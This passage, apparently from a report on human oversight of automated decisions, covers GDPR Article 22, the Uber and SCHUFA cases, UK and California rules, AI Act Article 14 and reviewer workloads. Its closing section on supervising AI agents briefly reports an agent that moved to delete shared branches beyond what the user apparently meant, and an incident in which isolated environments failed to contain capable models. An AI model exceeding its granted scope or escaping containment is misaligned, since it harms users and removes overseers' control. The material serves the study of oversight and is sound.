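In the EU, the main limit on this choice is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or "similarly significant" effects. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

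*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three cases in which an organisation may make a significant decision about a person solely by automated means: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions that use special-category data, such as health or ethnicity, need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

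Article 22 prohibits these decisions, so a bank must fit within an exception before it switches the system on. The article's wording, a "right not to be subject to" such decisions, could be read as letting an organisation go ahead until someone objects. The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines of 2017, and the Court of Justice of the EU later confirmed the prohibition.

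The Dutch authority applied the prohibition to Uber in August 2026 and fined the company €824,990,000. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. Drivers could not earn anything through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The French authority, CNIL, received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the case depended on a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions about drivers' accounts.

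Uber has appealed. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company's policies include human reviews. If those reviews came only after the software had blocked an account, they would count as a safeguard, but the original decision would still be solely automated, and a driver whose account was later restored would still have lost income while it was blocked.

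### What makes human involvement meaningful

Regulators ask whether human involvement in a decision was meaningful when they assess whether Article 22 applies. If any involvement were enough to avoid the article, a bank could pay someone to approve every automated decision without reviewing it.

The 2017 guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority consulted on more detailed guidance in March 2025 and published it that July. According to PPC Land, the draft required assessors to have real authority to overrule the system and to use that authority when warranted. The requirement to use it matters because an officer may formally have the authority while a manager questions every departure from the model.

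The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar view in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. According to Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog, the draft says reviewers should be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. The draft also rejects the argument that a decision involves people because people designed the system. The designers finished their work before the applicant's case existed, so they could not have considered it.

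California's privacy regulator has defined human involvement in binding rules, with duties that start on 1 January 2027. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision. The definition does not mention time, but a reviewer with 30 seconds per file could hardly do the analysis it requires.

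The bank's design must let officers see the file and change the result. Under these tests, officers should also be able to request documents, and the bank could set their workload by timing careful reviews in a trial. Whether officers then catch errors needs a separate test.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already the decision

SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that sells lenders scores predicting whether people will pay. After a lender refused someone a loan because of a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. SCHUFA explained its method in outline but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender had taken the decision.

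The Court of Justice disagreed on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

The Court was concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The lender could avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign the refusal. If the applicant asked for an explanation, the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could reply that it had made no decision. Treating the score as the decision puts the duties on SCHUFA, which can explain it.

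Under the judgment, a credit bureau's legal position depends on what its customers do. Whether a score counts as a decision or only as information can vary with how each bank uses it. The Court also didn't say how often a bank must follow a score to draw "strongly" on it. A bank that refuses 98 of 100 applicants below a certain score, whatever their income, almost certainly draws strongly on it. If the bank refuses 60 of 100 and its officers cite other reasons in their files, the answer is much less clear. A company that sells scores should therefore find out how customers use them and limit that use in its contracts.

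The same reasoning could apply outside credit, for example to a company that scores tenants for landlords or one that rates job candidates from its own database.

### Whether the EU has changed Article 22

Article 22 has not changed so far. The European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025, in a data-law bill separate from the amendments to the AI Act. According to PPC Land, the proposal would have turned the article into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful. It would also have specified that a company can fully automate a decision even if a person could have made it. That would have made the contract exception much easier to use, since a lender could no longer fail the necessity test merely because it had loan officers available.

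The member states' first compromise text dropped the restructuring, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that had opposed the change. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its full negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the European Parliament was expected to settle its position in February. The two institutions then have to negotiate, so the Commission's idea could still return. Until they agree, anyone building a system for the EU has to follow the existing prohibition.

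### The UK's permission with safeguards

The UK kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but Articles 22A to 22D replaced its Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The new articles permit most significant automated decisions without requiring a contract, consent or a specific law. The ICO describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

An organisation still needs an ordinary legal basis for using personal data. It must tell people about the decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. Decisions that use special-category data remain largely prohibited. The statute now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". When judging whether human involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision relied on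 profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.

Ministers can declare, with Parliament's approval, that a particular kind of review does or does not count as meaningful. They have this power under both the general rules and the parallel rules for the police in the *Data Protection Act 2018*. It could give organisations useful certainty, but a government in a hurry could also use it to approve token reviews.

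The ICO's draft guidance interprets the new rules broadly in some respects. If a decision, such as freezing a bank account, is significant for only some people, the organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it can reliably tell who will be seriously affected. But the draft excludes systems that only apply rules people have already set, such as one that declines a type of payment card. Depending on how the ICO words the final version, that exclusion could cover a calculation like Robodebt's averaging, whose victims needed a way to challenge it.

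The draft also includes an insurance example, in which the ICO says "the risk score is profiling" and the automated decision comes when the insurer bases a premium on it. This differs from SCHUFA, where the score itself could be the decision. UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the guidance is not yet final. The ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November.

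### What the ICO found among employers

The ICO published a report on recruitment on the same day as the draft. Between March 2025 and January 2026, it had spoken to more than 30 employers about their use of automated tools, and many described the tools as support for human decision-makers. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO often found no meaningful human involvement in practice and concluded that the tools themselves were taking significant decisions about candidates.

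The employers took part voluntarily, so the report cannot show how common the problem is across the UK. The true rate may be higher, since employers with something to hide had little reason to volunteer. These employers had misjudged which legal rules applied to them, so candidates probably went without safeguards.

The ICO accepted that automation helps employers handle many applications quickly and consistently, and it did not conclude that they should stop using the tools. It also praised some practices, including phone interviews for people whose disability kept them from using an automated test. Mondaq reports that the ICO expects regular testing and monthly bias reviews.

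### A recruiter who sees only the top 50

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications. A system ranks them, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 50 and invites 10 people to interview. The employer rejects the other 950 without anyone considering them individually.

The recruiter's involvement is meaningful for the 50, provided the recruiter does more than invite the ten with the highest scores. The 950 are the borderline case. The employer could argue that the system rejected nobody, because it only sorted a list that the recruiter was free to read to the end.

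| Test | How it applies to the 950 | Consequence for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Nobody weighed their cases, and losing the chance of a job is probably a significant effect | Unlawful unless an exception applies |
| Dutch guidance | The recruiter could not overrule a result without looking at it | The recruiter does not take the system outside Article 22 |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | No meaningful involvement, and the ranking relies on profiling | Lawful with safeguards, if the system uses no special-category data |
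| California's rules | Nobody analysed the output for these applicants together with other information | Notice and access duties from January 2027 |

The employer's argument is weak under all four tests. A freedom that the recruiter never uses does not help the person ranked 700th. Choosing the cut-off of 50 in advance does not strengthen the argument, because that choice did not involve considering any applicant.

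The three jurisdictions differ much more in the consequences than in the results. In the EU, the employer would probably rely on the contract exception. Under the 2017 guidelines, an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need automation to produce a shortlist. With 1,000, a recruiter could spend two minutes on each of the 950 in about 32 hours, so the employer would find it much harder to show that automation is necessary. In the UK, the employer needs no such exception, but must give rejected applicants a real chance to have a person look again. California generally lets people opt out of automated decisions, but exempts hiring tools that only assess a candidate's ability to do the job, if they work as intended and do not unlawfully discriminate.

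The employer could also read a random 50 of the 950. That would be a good way to find out whether the system overlooks strong candidates, but it would leave 900 people without any human involvement. If the employer wants to avoid a solely automated decision, someone has to look at each rejection with enough time to change it.

### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

The strictest rules apply only to solely automated decisions, so an organisation can gain a lot by adding a person who changes nothing. The bank with 2,000 refusals a month could pay someone to spend 30 seconds on each, which would take about 17 hours. Deciding each case properly, at 15 minutes each, would take 500 hours. If nobody examines the arrangement closely, the 30-second check takes the bank outside Article 22, and refused customers lose their right under that article to contest the result, which leaves them worse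 off than under an openly automated system with safeguards.

The test of meaningful involvement forbids reviewers from simply signing off on the system's decisions, but enforcing it requires evidence from inside the organisation. A regulator would need to know how long reviewers spend on a file, what they see and how often they disagree with the system. A customer who receives a signed refusal letter does not have this information. Even with it, a low rate of disagreement could mean either that reviewers defer to the system or that the system is accurate.

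The SCHUFA judgment removes part of the incentive to pretend that decisions are not automated, because a signature from someone at the bank does not stop the credit score from being the decision. The UK has reduced this incentive differently, by usually letting organisations keep taking automated decisions if they admit to them. But this also gives organisations less reason to involve a person before harm occurs, which Uber's drivers would have needed.

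A better solution is to base safeguards on how a decision affects someone, regardless of how much a human contributed to it. The Council of Europe's convention moves in this direction, because its right to contest covers decisions that an AI system "substantially informed" as well as those it made. The AI Act's human oversight duties will likewise apply to high-risk systems that only advise a person. The obvious objection is that organisations would face higher costs from handling challenges to many more decisions. Those costs are easier to justify for decisions about loans and jobs than for minor ones, which the requirement of a significant effect already excludes.

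### Whether people should have a right to a human decision

The idea that a person must take certain decisions predates modern AI. A French law of 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that assess human behaviour, and the EU adopted a general version of this rule in 1995.

One argument for the right to human intervention is that a person can consider the circumstances of a particular case. Suppose an applicant missed three loan payments while in hospital. A model trained on payment records treats them like any other missed payments, while an officer can ask what happened and see that it is unlikely to happen again. The designers of general rules never foresee every case, so someone has to be able to recognise the cases they missed. In the Dutch childcare affair, officials rarely considered a family's circumstances, and the results were terrible.

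Another argument concerns dignity. Someone who loses their livelihood has a claim to be considered as an individual by somebody who can answer for the result. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, took a similar view of the Uber case, saying that a human being should have looked at the deactivations first, according to PPC Land. The argument holds even if the software is accurate, because it concerns how an organisation treats a person as well as whether it reaches the right answer.

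Critics can reply that people often make worse decisions than software. Amsterdam's caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals, and recruiters at large US companies favoured applicants with white-sounding names. People also get tired, and two officers may treat the same file differently. A wrong refusal from an overworked official who barely read the application does little to respect the applicant's dignity. If software makes fewer mistakes, insisting on a human decision means accepting that wrong decisions will harm more people.

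This objection is strong where the software is better, but an organisation has to show that its own system is better. In Amsterdam's pilot, the model was hardly better than the caseworkers. Software can also repeat one mistake everywhere it is used. An applicant whom one recruiter misjudges can try another employer, but if every employer uses the same ranking system, they may all reject the applicant for the same bad reason.

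Accuracy is a good reason to let a system decide first in routine cases with reliable records, but a person should be able to change the result because the particular case needs to be heard. A person should decide from the start when the answer depends on facts that no database contains, such as whether a parent's explanation is credible, or when the decision could cause irreversible harm.

Suppose 10,000 people who would repay apply for loans. Officers alone would wrongly refuse 600 of them, and the model alone would wrongly refuse 400. If half of those 400 ask for a review and officers correct three-quarters of the cases they review, 250 people remain wrongly refused, fewer than under either the officers or the model alone. If only one in ten asks, 370 remain wrongly refused. The refusal letter should therefore state clearly that a person will reconsider the case on request, and explain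 how to ask.

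## Building the means to understand, override and stop a system

A person can properly reconsider a refused loan only if they can see why the model recommended refusal and can change the result. The AI Act therefore requires providers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively, and deployers to appoint people able to oversee them. For listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring, both duties start in December 2027.

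A company cannot avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk. A bank that avoids Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone sign its refusals would still have to comply with the AI Act.

### What Article 14 asks providers to build

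Article 14(4) lists five things that the people overseeing a system must be able to do. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, adds "as appropriate and proportionate", so a riskier system needs stronger measures. The table shows how a company that sells a scoring model to a bank could make each point testable. The numbers are examples, since the Act contains none.

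| Article 14(4) | Design requirement | Feature | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | Officers know where the model is weak and learn quickly when it behaves oddly | A list of known weaknesses, and an alert when the refusal rate leaves its usual range | Replay a day's applications with incomes missing a digit: the alert arrives within an hour |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | Officers form their own view in some cases | A screen that hides the recommendation until the officer has recorded a provisional decision | Try to open the recommendation first: the system refuses |
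| (c) Interpret the output | Officers can tell what drove a result | The main factors, their source records and the smallest change that would reverse the result | Officers predict the effect of a changed fact in 20 files and get at least 18 right |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | An officer can change any result without a manager's approval | "Agree" and "change" buttons of equal size, with one short field for reasons | Change 20 refusals: every letter and connected record shows the new result |
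| (e) Stop the system | An officer can halt it within a minute without losing any applications | A button that holds unsent refusals and moves open cases to a manual queue | Press it during a busy rehearsal: no refusal goes out and no case disappears |

For point (a), it would help an officer deciding a case to know that the model is unreliable for people who moved to the country in the last two years. A general warning that the model can make mistakes is no use. The provider should also not rely on the model to recognise cases it cannot handle. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, lists this reliance among several mistaken assumptions about oversight. Under its approach, a benefits system would alert a person when, for example, income records conflict with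 what the applicant declared.

Point (b) is the weakest of the five because it requires only awareness of automation bias. A provider could try to satisfy it with a warning banner, though people can know about a bias and still give in to it. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system is set to produce some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether staff notice. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because in live use staff could act on a wrong output.

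For point (c), AESIA recommends *counterfactual explanations*, which describe what would have changed the result. An officer might read that the model would have recommended approval if the applicant's debts had been €4,000 lower, and then check whether the debts are correct. But explanations can mislead. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with a model's advice. When the advice was wrong and came with a simple explanation, they chose the right treatment less often. The screen should therefore show the underlying records next to the explanation.

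Under point (d), an officer can ignore the recommendation, replace it before it takes effect, or undo it afterwards. Undoing it is hardest because the applicant may already have the refusal letter and other systems may have copied the refusal. AESIA also wants the system to log the action it proposed and the one the person took. Without both records, the bank cannot count how often its officers disagree with the model.

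The "safe state" in point (e) depends on what the system does. A bank can hold its unsent refusals, but a benefits agency that held all payments would leave people without rent money, so it might continue paying last month's amounts. AESIA pairs immediate deactivation with a continuity plan. The bank with 10,000 applications a month would need 2,500 hours to decide them all by hand. If nobody has planned which applications can wait, officers will be reluctant to stop the system even when they should.

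### Two people for remote biometric identification

*Remote biometric identification* means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database, for example when a stadium's cameras search the crowd for banned fans. A passport gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo does not count. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

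Suppose a system produces 200 false matches a year and each reviewer wrongly confirms one in ten. If two reviewers make their mistakes independently, about 2 false matches get past both. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, 20 get through, as many as with one reviewer. Real results will probably fall in between, because a blurry image that misleads one person is likely to mislead another.

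The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, where the second reviewer confirms or challenges the first reviewer's decision, from a parallel check, where neither knows the other's view. A parallel check fits the word "separately" better. The system should hide the first reviewer's decision from the second and keep the identification locked until both have confirmed it. A tester can try to unlock it with one confirmation, and then with two from the same account, and both attempts should fail.

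EU or national law can waive the second reviewer as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. This can be justified, for example in an urgent search for a missing child when only one trained officer is on duty. But the exception covers some of the uses where a false match does the most harm, because it could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

Police still face other limits under the European Commission's *Article 26*. To search recorded footage for a particular suspect, they generally need authorisation, either beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an authority whose decisions are subject to independent review. They also cannot make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the match alone.

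### What falls between the provider and the deployer

Article 14 mainly concerns the product. It requires the provider to build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, tell the deployer which measures to carry out, or do both. Under Article 26, which concerns the system's use, the deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to believe the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

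Neither article specifies how much time a reviewer should have. "Support" could include time, but Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. Because the deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, the provider could close this gap by stating in them that a careful review takes about six minutes. A provider has little reason to publish a figure that makes its product look expensive, so a buyer should ask for one before signing the contract.

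An override can also fail between systems. When an officer reverses a refusal, the vendor's software may show the new result while the bank's own letter system sends out the old one. Neither the vendor nor the bank built the whole path from the officer's click to the applicant's letter, so their contract should say who tests all of it.

McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, is largely right that nobody says exactly who the overseer is, because Article 26 describes the qualities the person needs but not their position or workload. McClune's complaint that nobody says how to enforce the oversight requirement goes too far. National market surveillance authorities received their enforcement powers in August 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), although they cannot use them for these duties until the duties apply.

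Deployers may still find it hard to know what an authority will accept. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes teams that point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight, but a chart cannot show whether the person named on it has ever opened the system. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only classification, and that guidance on the duties themselves is to follow. A draft European standard listed in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) does cover reaction times and overloaded reviewers.

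### Dividing oversight between people

A bank needs more than one kind of overseer, because an officer with a single file and an analyst with a year of results can notice and change different things. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a framework for dividing the work. It has a *task layer*, which includes the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them, and an *oversight layer*, in which people monitor the task layer and intervene. Oversight itself takes at least three forms, which would look like this at the bank:

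| Form of oversight | Who | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Loan officer | Single applications | Change a result before it takes effect |
| Systemic | Data analyst | Patterns over days or weeks | Have the model retrained, or change the threshold or the officers' workload |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Legal and contractual duties | Require a correction or restrict the system's use |

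One person can have several of these roles. The loan officer, for example, uses the model to do a job in the task layer and also oversees it in real time. Information also has to move between the roles. An officer who sees the same odd refusal three times in a week can correct all three, but only the analyst can find out whether the model has a fault.

Gaube and colleagues also set out five conditions for successful oversight, which can help a bank find out why someone missed an error. Suppose an officer approves a refusal that was based on another person's debt:

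1. *Information availability*: did the file show where the debt record came from?
2. *Information detection*: could the officer notice that the address on it was different?
3. *Information interpretation*: did the officer understand that this might mean a mix-up between two people?
4. *Oversight capability*: did the officer have the skills, the permission and the willingness to act?
5. *Intervention feasibility*: was there a practical way to correct the record, or could only the credit bureau do that?

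Each failure needs a different remedy. More training would not help if the screen never showed the address.

The researchers applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore expose a flaw on paper, but the researchers have not yet shown that organisations using it make fewer harmful decisions.

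### Why unfairness to a group shows up only in totals

Gaube and colleagues give group fairness as an example of something to monitor across many decisions. A loan officer usually cannot detect unfairness between groups from individual cases, because each unfair refusal comes with a plausible reason. A woman might be refused for her short credit history, which does make repayment harder to predict. The officer reviews only refusals, and so does not see that the model approved a man with an equally short history.

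Small samples also hide the pattern. Suppose that among people who would repay, the model refuses 8% of women and 5% of men. Among 100 such women and 100 such men, it would wrongly refuse 8 women and 5 men. Even if the model treated both groups alike, a difference of three or more in either direction would occur by chance nearly half the time. Among 5,000 women and 5,000 men, the model would wrongly refuse 400 women and 250 men, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain.

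An officer who did learn of the disparity could not properly correct it one file at a time. Approving doubtful applications from women but not from men would treat applicants differently because of their sex. The analyst can look for the cause, such as a feature that penalises career breaks, and change the model for everyone. Only the analyst needs data on the applicants' sex, so the officers' screen can hide it.

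### Giving reviewers the authority to disagree

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they received. Client advisers were allowed to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Under these conditions, an override button would have met the design requirement without giving the advisers much control.

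Incentives can have the same effect without any prohibition. In the EDPS's account of Robodebt, many employees processed debt notices without a proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises research by Sterz and colleagues that identifies four things an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the intention to do the job properly. A target can undermine that intention even when the other three are in place.

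In May 2026 the EDPS turned its analysis into the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* for EU institutions. It is a self-assessment tool rather than a test of legal compliance, but a bank or benefits office could use most of it. These items address the failures in Poland most directly:

- Reviewers can pause the entire system if they suspect a general fault, "without risk of reprisal or adverse consequences".
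- Each reviewer has a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while reviewing.
- The system shows a confidence score with each output.
- The organisation records and analyses every override.
- More than one person independently reviews decisions with legal or otherwise serious effects, and a documented procedure settles disagreements.

An employer that prohibits reprisals for overriding the system needs evidence that the rule is working. It could exclude override rates from individual performance reviews, and check each year whether the people who stopped the system later received worse ratings or shifts. Confidence scores also need checking, because a badly calibrated score will make reviewers trust the system when they should not.

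The EDPS also warns against using reviewers to make up for a bad system. It says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly or avoid harm should not go into use until the underlying problem is fixed. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. IBM relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many lacked the time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough to do so.

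Suppose the bank's officers correctly reverse 300 of the model's 2,000 refusals in a month, but this is only half of the wrong ones. The other 300 wrong refusals reach applicants. The bank could decide in advance to suspend the model if more than 5% of its refusals are wrong. It should measure this by having independent staff recheck a random sample. If it counted overrides instead, a manager who wanted to keep the system running would have a reason to discourage them.

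### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a larger lender's model recommends 2,000 refusals a day, and a careful review takes six minutes. The reviews take 200 hours in total, so the lender needs 29 reviewers working seven hours each. If it employs only four, each case gets about 50 seconds. That is enough time to read the recommendation and click, but not to compare records or phone the applicant.

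Faas and colleagues set a similar task in four workshops. Participants with a background in psychology or computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as learning where the system was weak or concentrating on borderline cases. They also wanted to know exactly what their job was and to contribute something meaningful. The workshops were small and did not involve professional reviewers of AI systems, but the results suggest that a boring, hopeless task will also weaken a reviewer's intention to do it well.

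A workload limit shows managers when they have too few reviewers. At six minutes per case, a reviewer can handle 70 cases in a shift. The software could be set to block a 71st assignment and hold the refusal letter until someone has reviewed the case. With four reviewers, 1,720 cases would be left over on the first day, and managers would have to hire more people or use the model for fewer decisions. Without a limit, reviewers facing the same shortage click through cases faster, and no manager has to approve the change.

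Independent second reviews add to the number of reviewers needed. The lender would need 58 in total if all 2,000 cases received a second review, or 32 if only the 200 most serious did.

A lender that can afford only four reviewers should have them review some refusals carefully rather than all of them quickly. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 refusals are wrong, and reviewers catch 5% of errors in 50 seconds and 60% in six minutes. If the four rushed through all 2,000, they would catch 5 errors. If they carefully reviewed a random 280 in the same time, they would catch about 8. If they chose 280 in which the records conflicted or the applicant had sent new information, and 70 of those were wrong, they would catch 42. But the other 1,720 refusals would be solely automated decisions, because nobody would have considered them, and in the EU the lender would need an exception under Article 22.

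### Responsibility without control

An overloaded reviewer can take the blame for errors that the job made almost inevitable. M. C. Elish, cited by Gaube and colleagues, called this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, the person nearest to the failure can similarly absorb the blame and protect the company that designed the system.

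One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been watching a television show on a phone, according to the EDPS. US accident investigators found that the distraction had kept the driver from acting in time, but also that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers were paying attention. The driver was at fault, but so was Uber, because it relied on a person to stay alert for hours while the car usually drove itself, and people are known to be bad at this.

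The same can happen in an office. If one of the four reviewers approves a wrong refusal, the log records the reviewer's name and the time of the click, but not that a manager had assigned that reviewer 500 cases for the day. A fairer log would also record the number of cases waiting, the time available and who set the workload. The EDPS recommends investigating the underlying causes of every failure, so that the organisation corrects its procedures instead of finding a scapegoat.

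Reviewers should still answer for what they could control. The employer can reasonably hold a reviewer responsible for approving the refusal without opening the file if they had six minutes, clear records and the authority to change the result. If they had only 50 seconds, whoever set that limit is mainly responsible.

### Whether deployers can afford it

The larger lender would have to hire 29 reviewers, and might need 34 to cover holidays and illness. If each of the 34 costs €50,000 a year and the lender operates 250 days a year, the reviews cost €3.40 per refusal. For a mortgage or a car loan, that is a small price for a check that might change the result, even if the lender bought the system to save staff time. It would be excessive for a dispute over a €5 refund, but deciding such disputes is not a high-risk use under the AI Act.

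A small lender with 20 refusals a day needs only two hours of daily review, which one employee could do. But training, documentation and a continuity plan cost it nearly as much as they would a firm ten times its size, and it may have nobody available for an independent second review. Providers can reduce these costs for small deployers by building the tools and training material once for all their customers. Article 14 also allows measures to vary with the risk, so a small lender should not need a control room.

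McClune argues that oversight should cost a little at first and save much more later. Robodebt gives this only weak support. It cost the government far more than officials had expected to save, but more reviewers would not have made the scheme lawful, and one disaster is little evidence of what a typical deployer would save. A stronger argument for making oversight a legal duty is that, if review is voluntary, a lender that pays for it has higher costs than a competitor that leaves refused customers to bear the losses from its mistakes. The AI Act will only partly remove the competitor's advantage, because lenders with older, unchanged models can remain outside its high-risk rules.

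A deployer that cannot carefully review every refusal can still use a model to approve straightforward applications and leave the rest to its officers. This would save less time than full automation would, but the deployer would avoid falsely claiming that someone with 50 seconds per case was in control.

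## Keeping people in charge of AI agents

A loan officer can review a refusal because the model produces a single recommendation for each application. An *AI agent* carries out a task through many actions of its own, such as opening files, running code or sending messages, and the person who set the task may see nothing until it is finished.

Suppose a benefits office has 500 applications with missing documents. It tells an AI agent to write to the applicants, file whatever they send, and close the applications of those who don't reply. At eight actions per application, the job takes 4,000 actions. At two seconds per action, the agent needs a little over two hours, not counting the wait for replies. A caseworker who spent 20 seconds checking each action would need about 22 hours.

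Even that check would miss harm that comes from the way actions combine. Writing to the address on file, waiting 14 days and closing an unanswered application may each follow the rules. But if 40 addresses are out of date, the agent closes the applications of 40 people who never got the letter. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 that when agents work for hours, days or weeks, monitoring individual actions is no longer enough to track the overall aim of their work.

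*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes a prediction, a recommendation, a decision and its execution. A scoring model stops at the recommendation, while the benefits agent continues through to closing the file. The office therefore has to control what the agent can do as well as which data it can read.

### Ways to supervise an agent

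| Arrangement | At the benefits office | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for each action | A caseworker approves all 4,000 actions | 22 hours of work, with fading attention |
| Limits set in advance | The agent can read files and send letters but cannot touch payments | Someone has to foresee what the agent will need |
| Approval for actions that staff cannot undo | A caseworker approves each closure | Someone has to judge what staff can really undo |
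| Checkpoints | The agent stops after 20 letters, and again before any closure | Work waits, and nobody sees what happens in between |
| Logs reviewed afterwards | An analyst reads a sample the next day | The harm has already happened |
| Automatic monitor | A second model checks actions and calls a caseworker | Missed problems, false alarms and computing costs |
| Halt function | A supervisor stops everything | Half-finished work, and someone has to notice the problem first |

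Limits set in advance should come first because they work even when no one is watching the agent. An agent without access to the payment system cannot easily pay the wrong person. But limits can fail too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned from a July incident that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now also monitors all internal uses in which its models have tools.

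Checkpoints are the best protection against harmful combinations. Before the closures, a caseworker could compare the list of unanswered letters with the post returned undelivered, and would probably find many of the 40 people.

### What staff can really undo

Anthropic decides which actions need checking in Claude Code, its AI agent for writing and running software, based on whether they can be undone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those in the user's project without a check, because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. A monitor checks most other actions, including commands and anything that reaches outside the project.

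This works well for code, but a benefits office needs a stricter definition of reversibility. Staff can reopen a closed application and fully restore the record in a few clicks, but that does not help a family that has already missed the rent. The office should ask whether staff could restore the applicant's position, and whether anyone would notice the mistake in time to do so. An agent may then draft letters freely but needs a person's approval to close an application.

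The approval must also cover the specific action. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated lines of work on the code), and the agent moved to delete branches on the shared server when the user may have meant only local ones. An approval screen at the benefits office should therefore show the applicant's name and the consequence of the action, instead of a request to "continue processing".

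### How often people say yes

Claude Code originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to that article. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% in August 2026. These figures exclude actions users had already exempted from approval. By that month, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission requests or told the software to stop asking about commands.

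People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analyses millions of interactions with its agents. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving steps to watching the work and stepping in. Part of the difference may arise because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

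As with loan officers who rarely overrule a model, we can't tell from a 97% approval rate alone whether anybody is checking. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves 990, or 99%, and someone who never reads them approves all 1,000. Users who approve 97% refuse 30 requests, which could include all of the dangerous ones or none.

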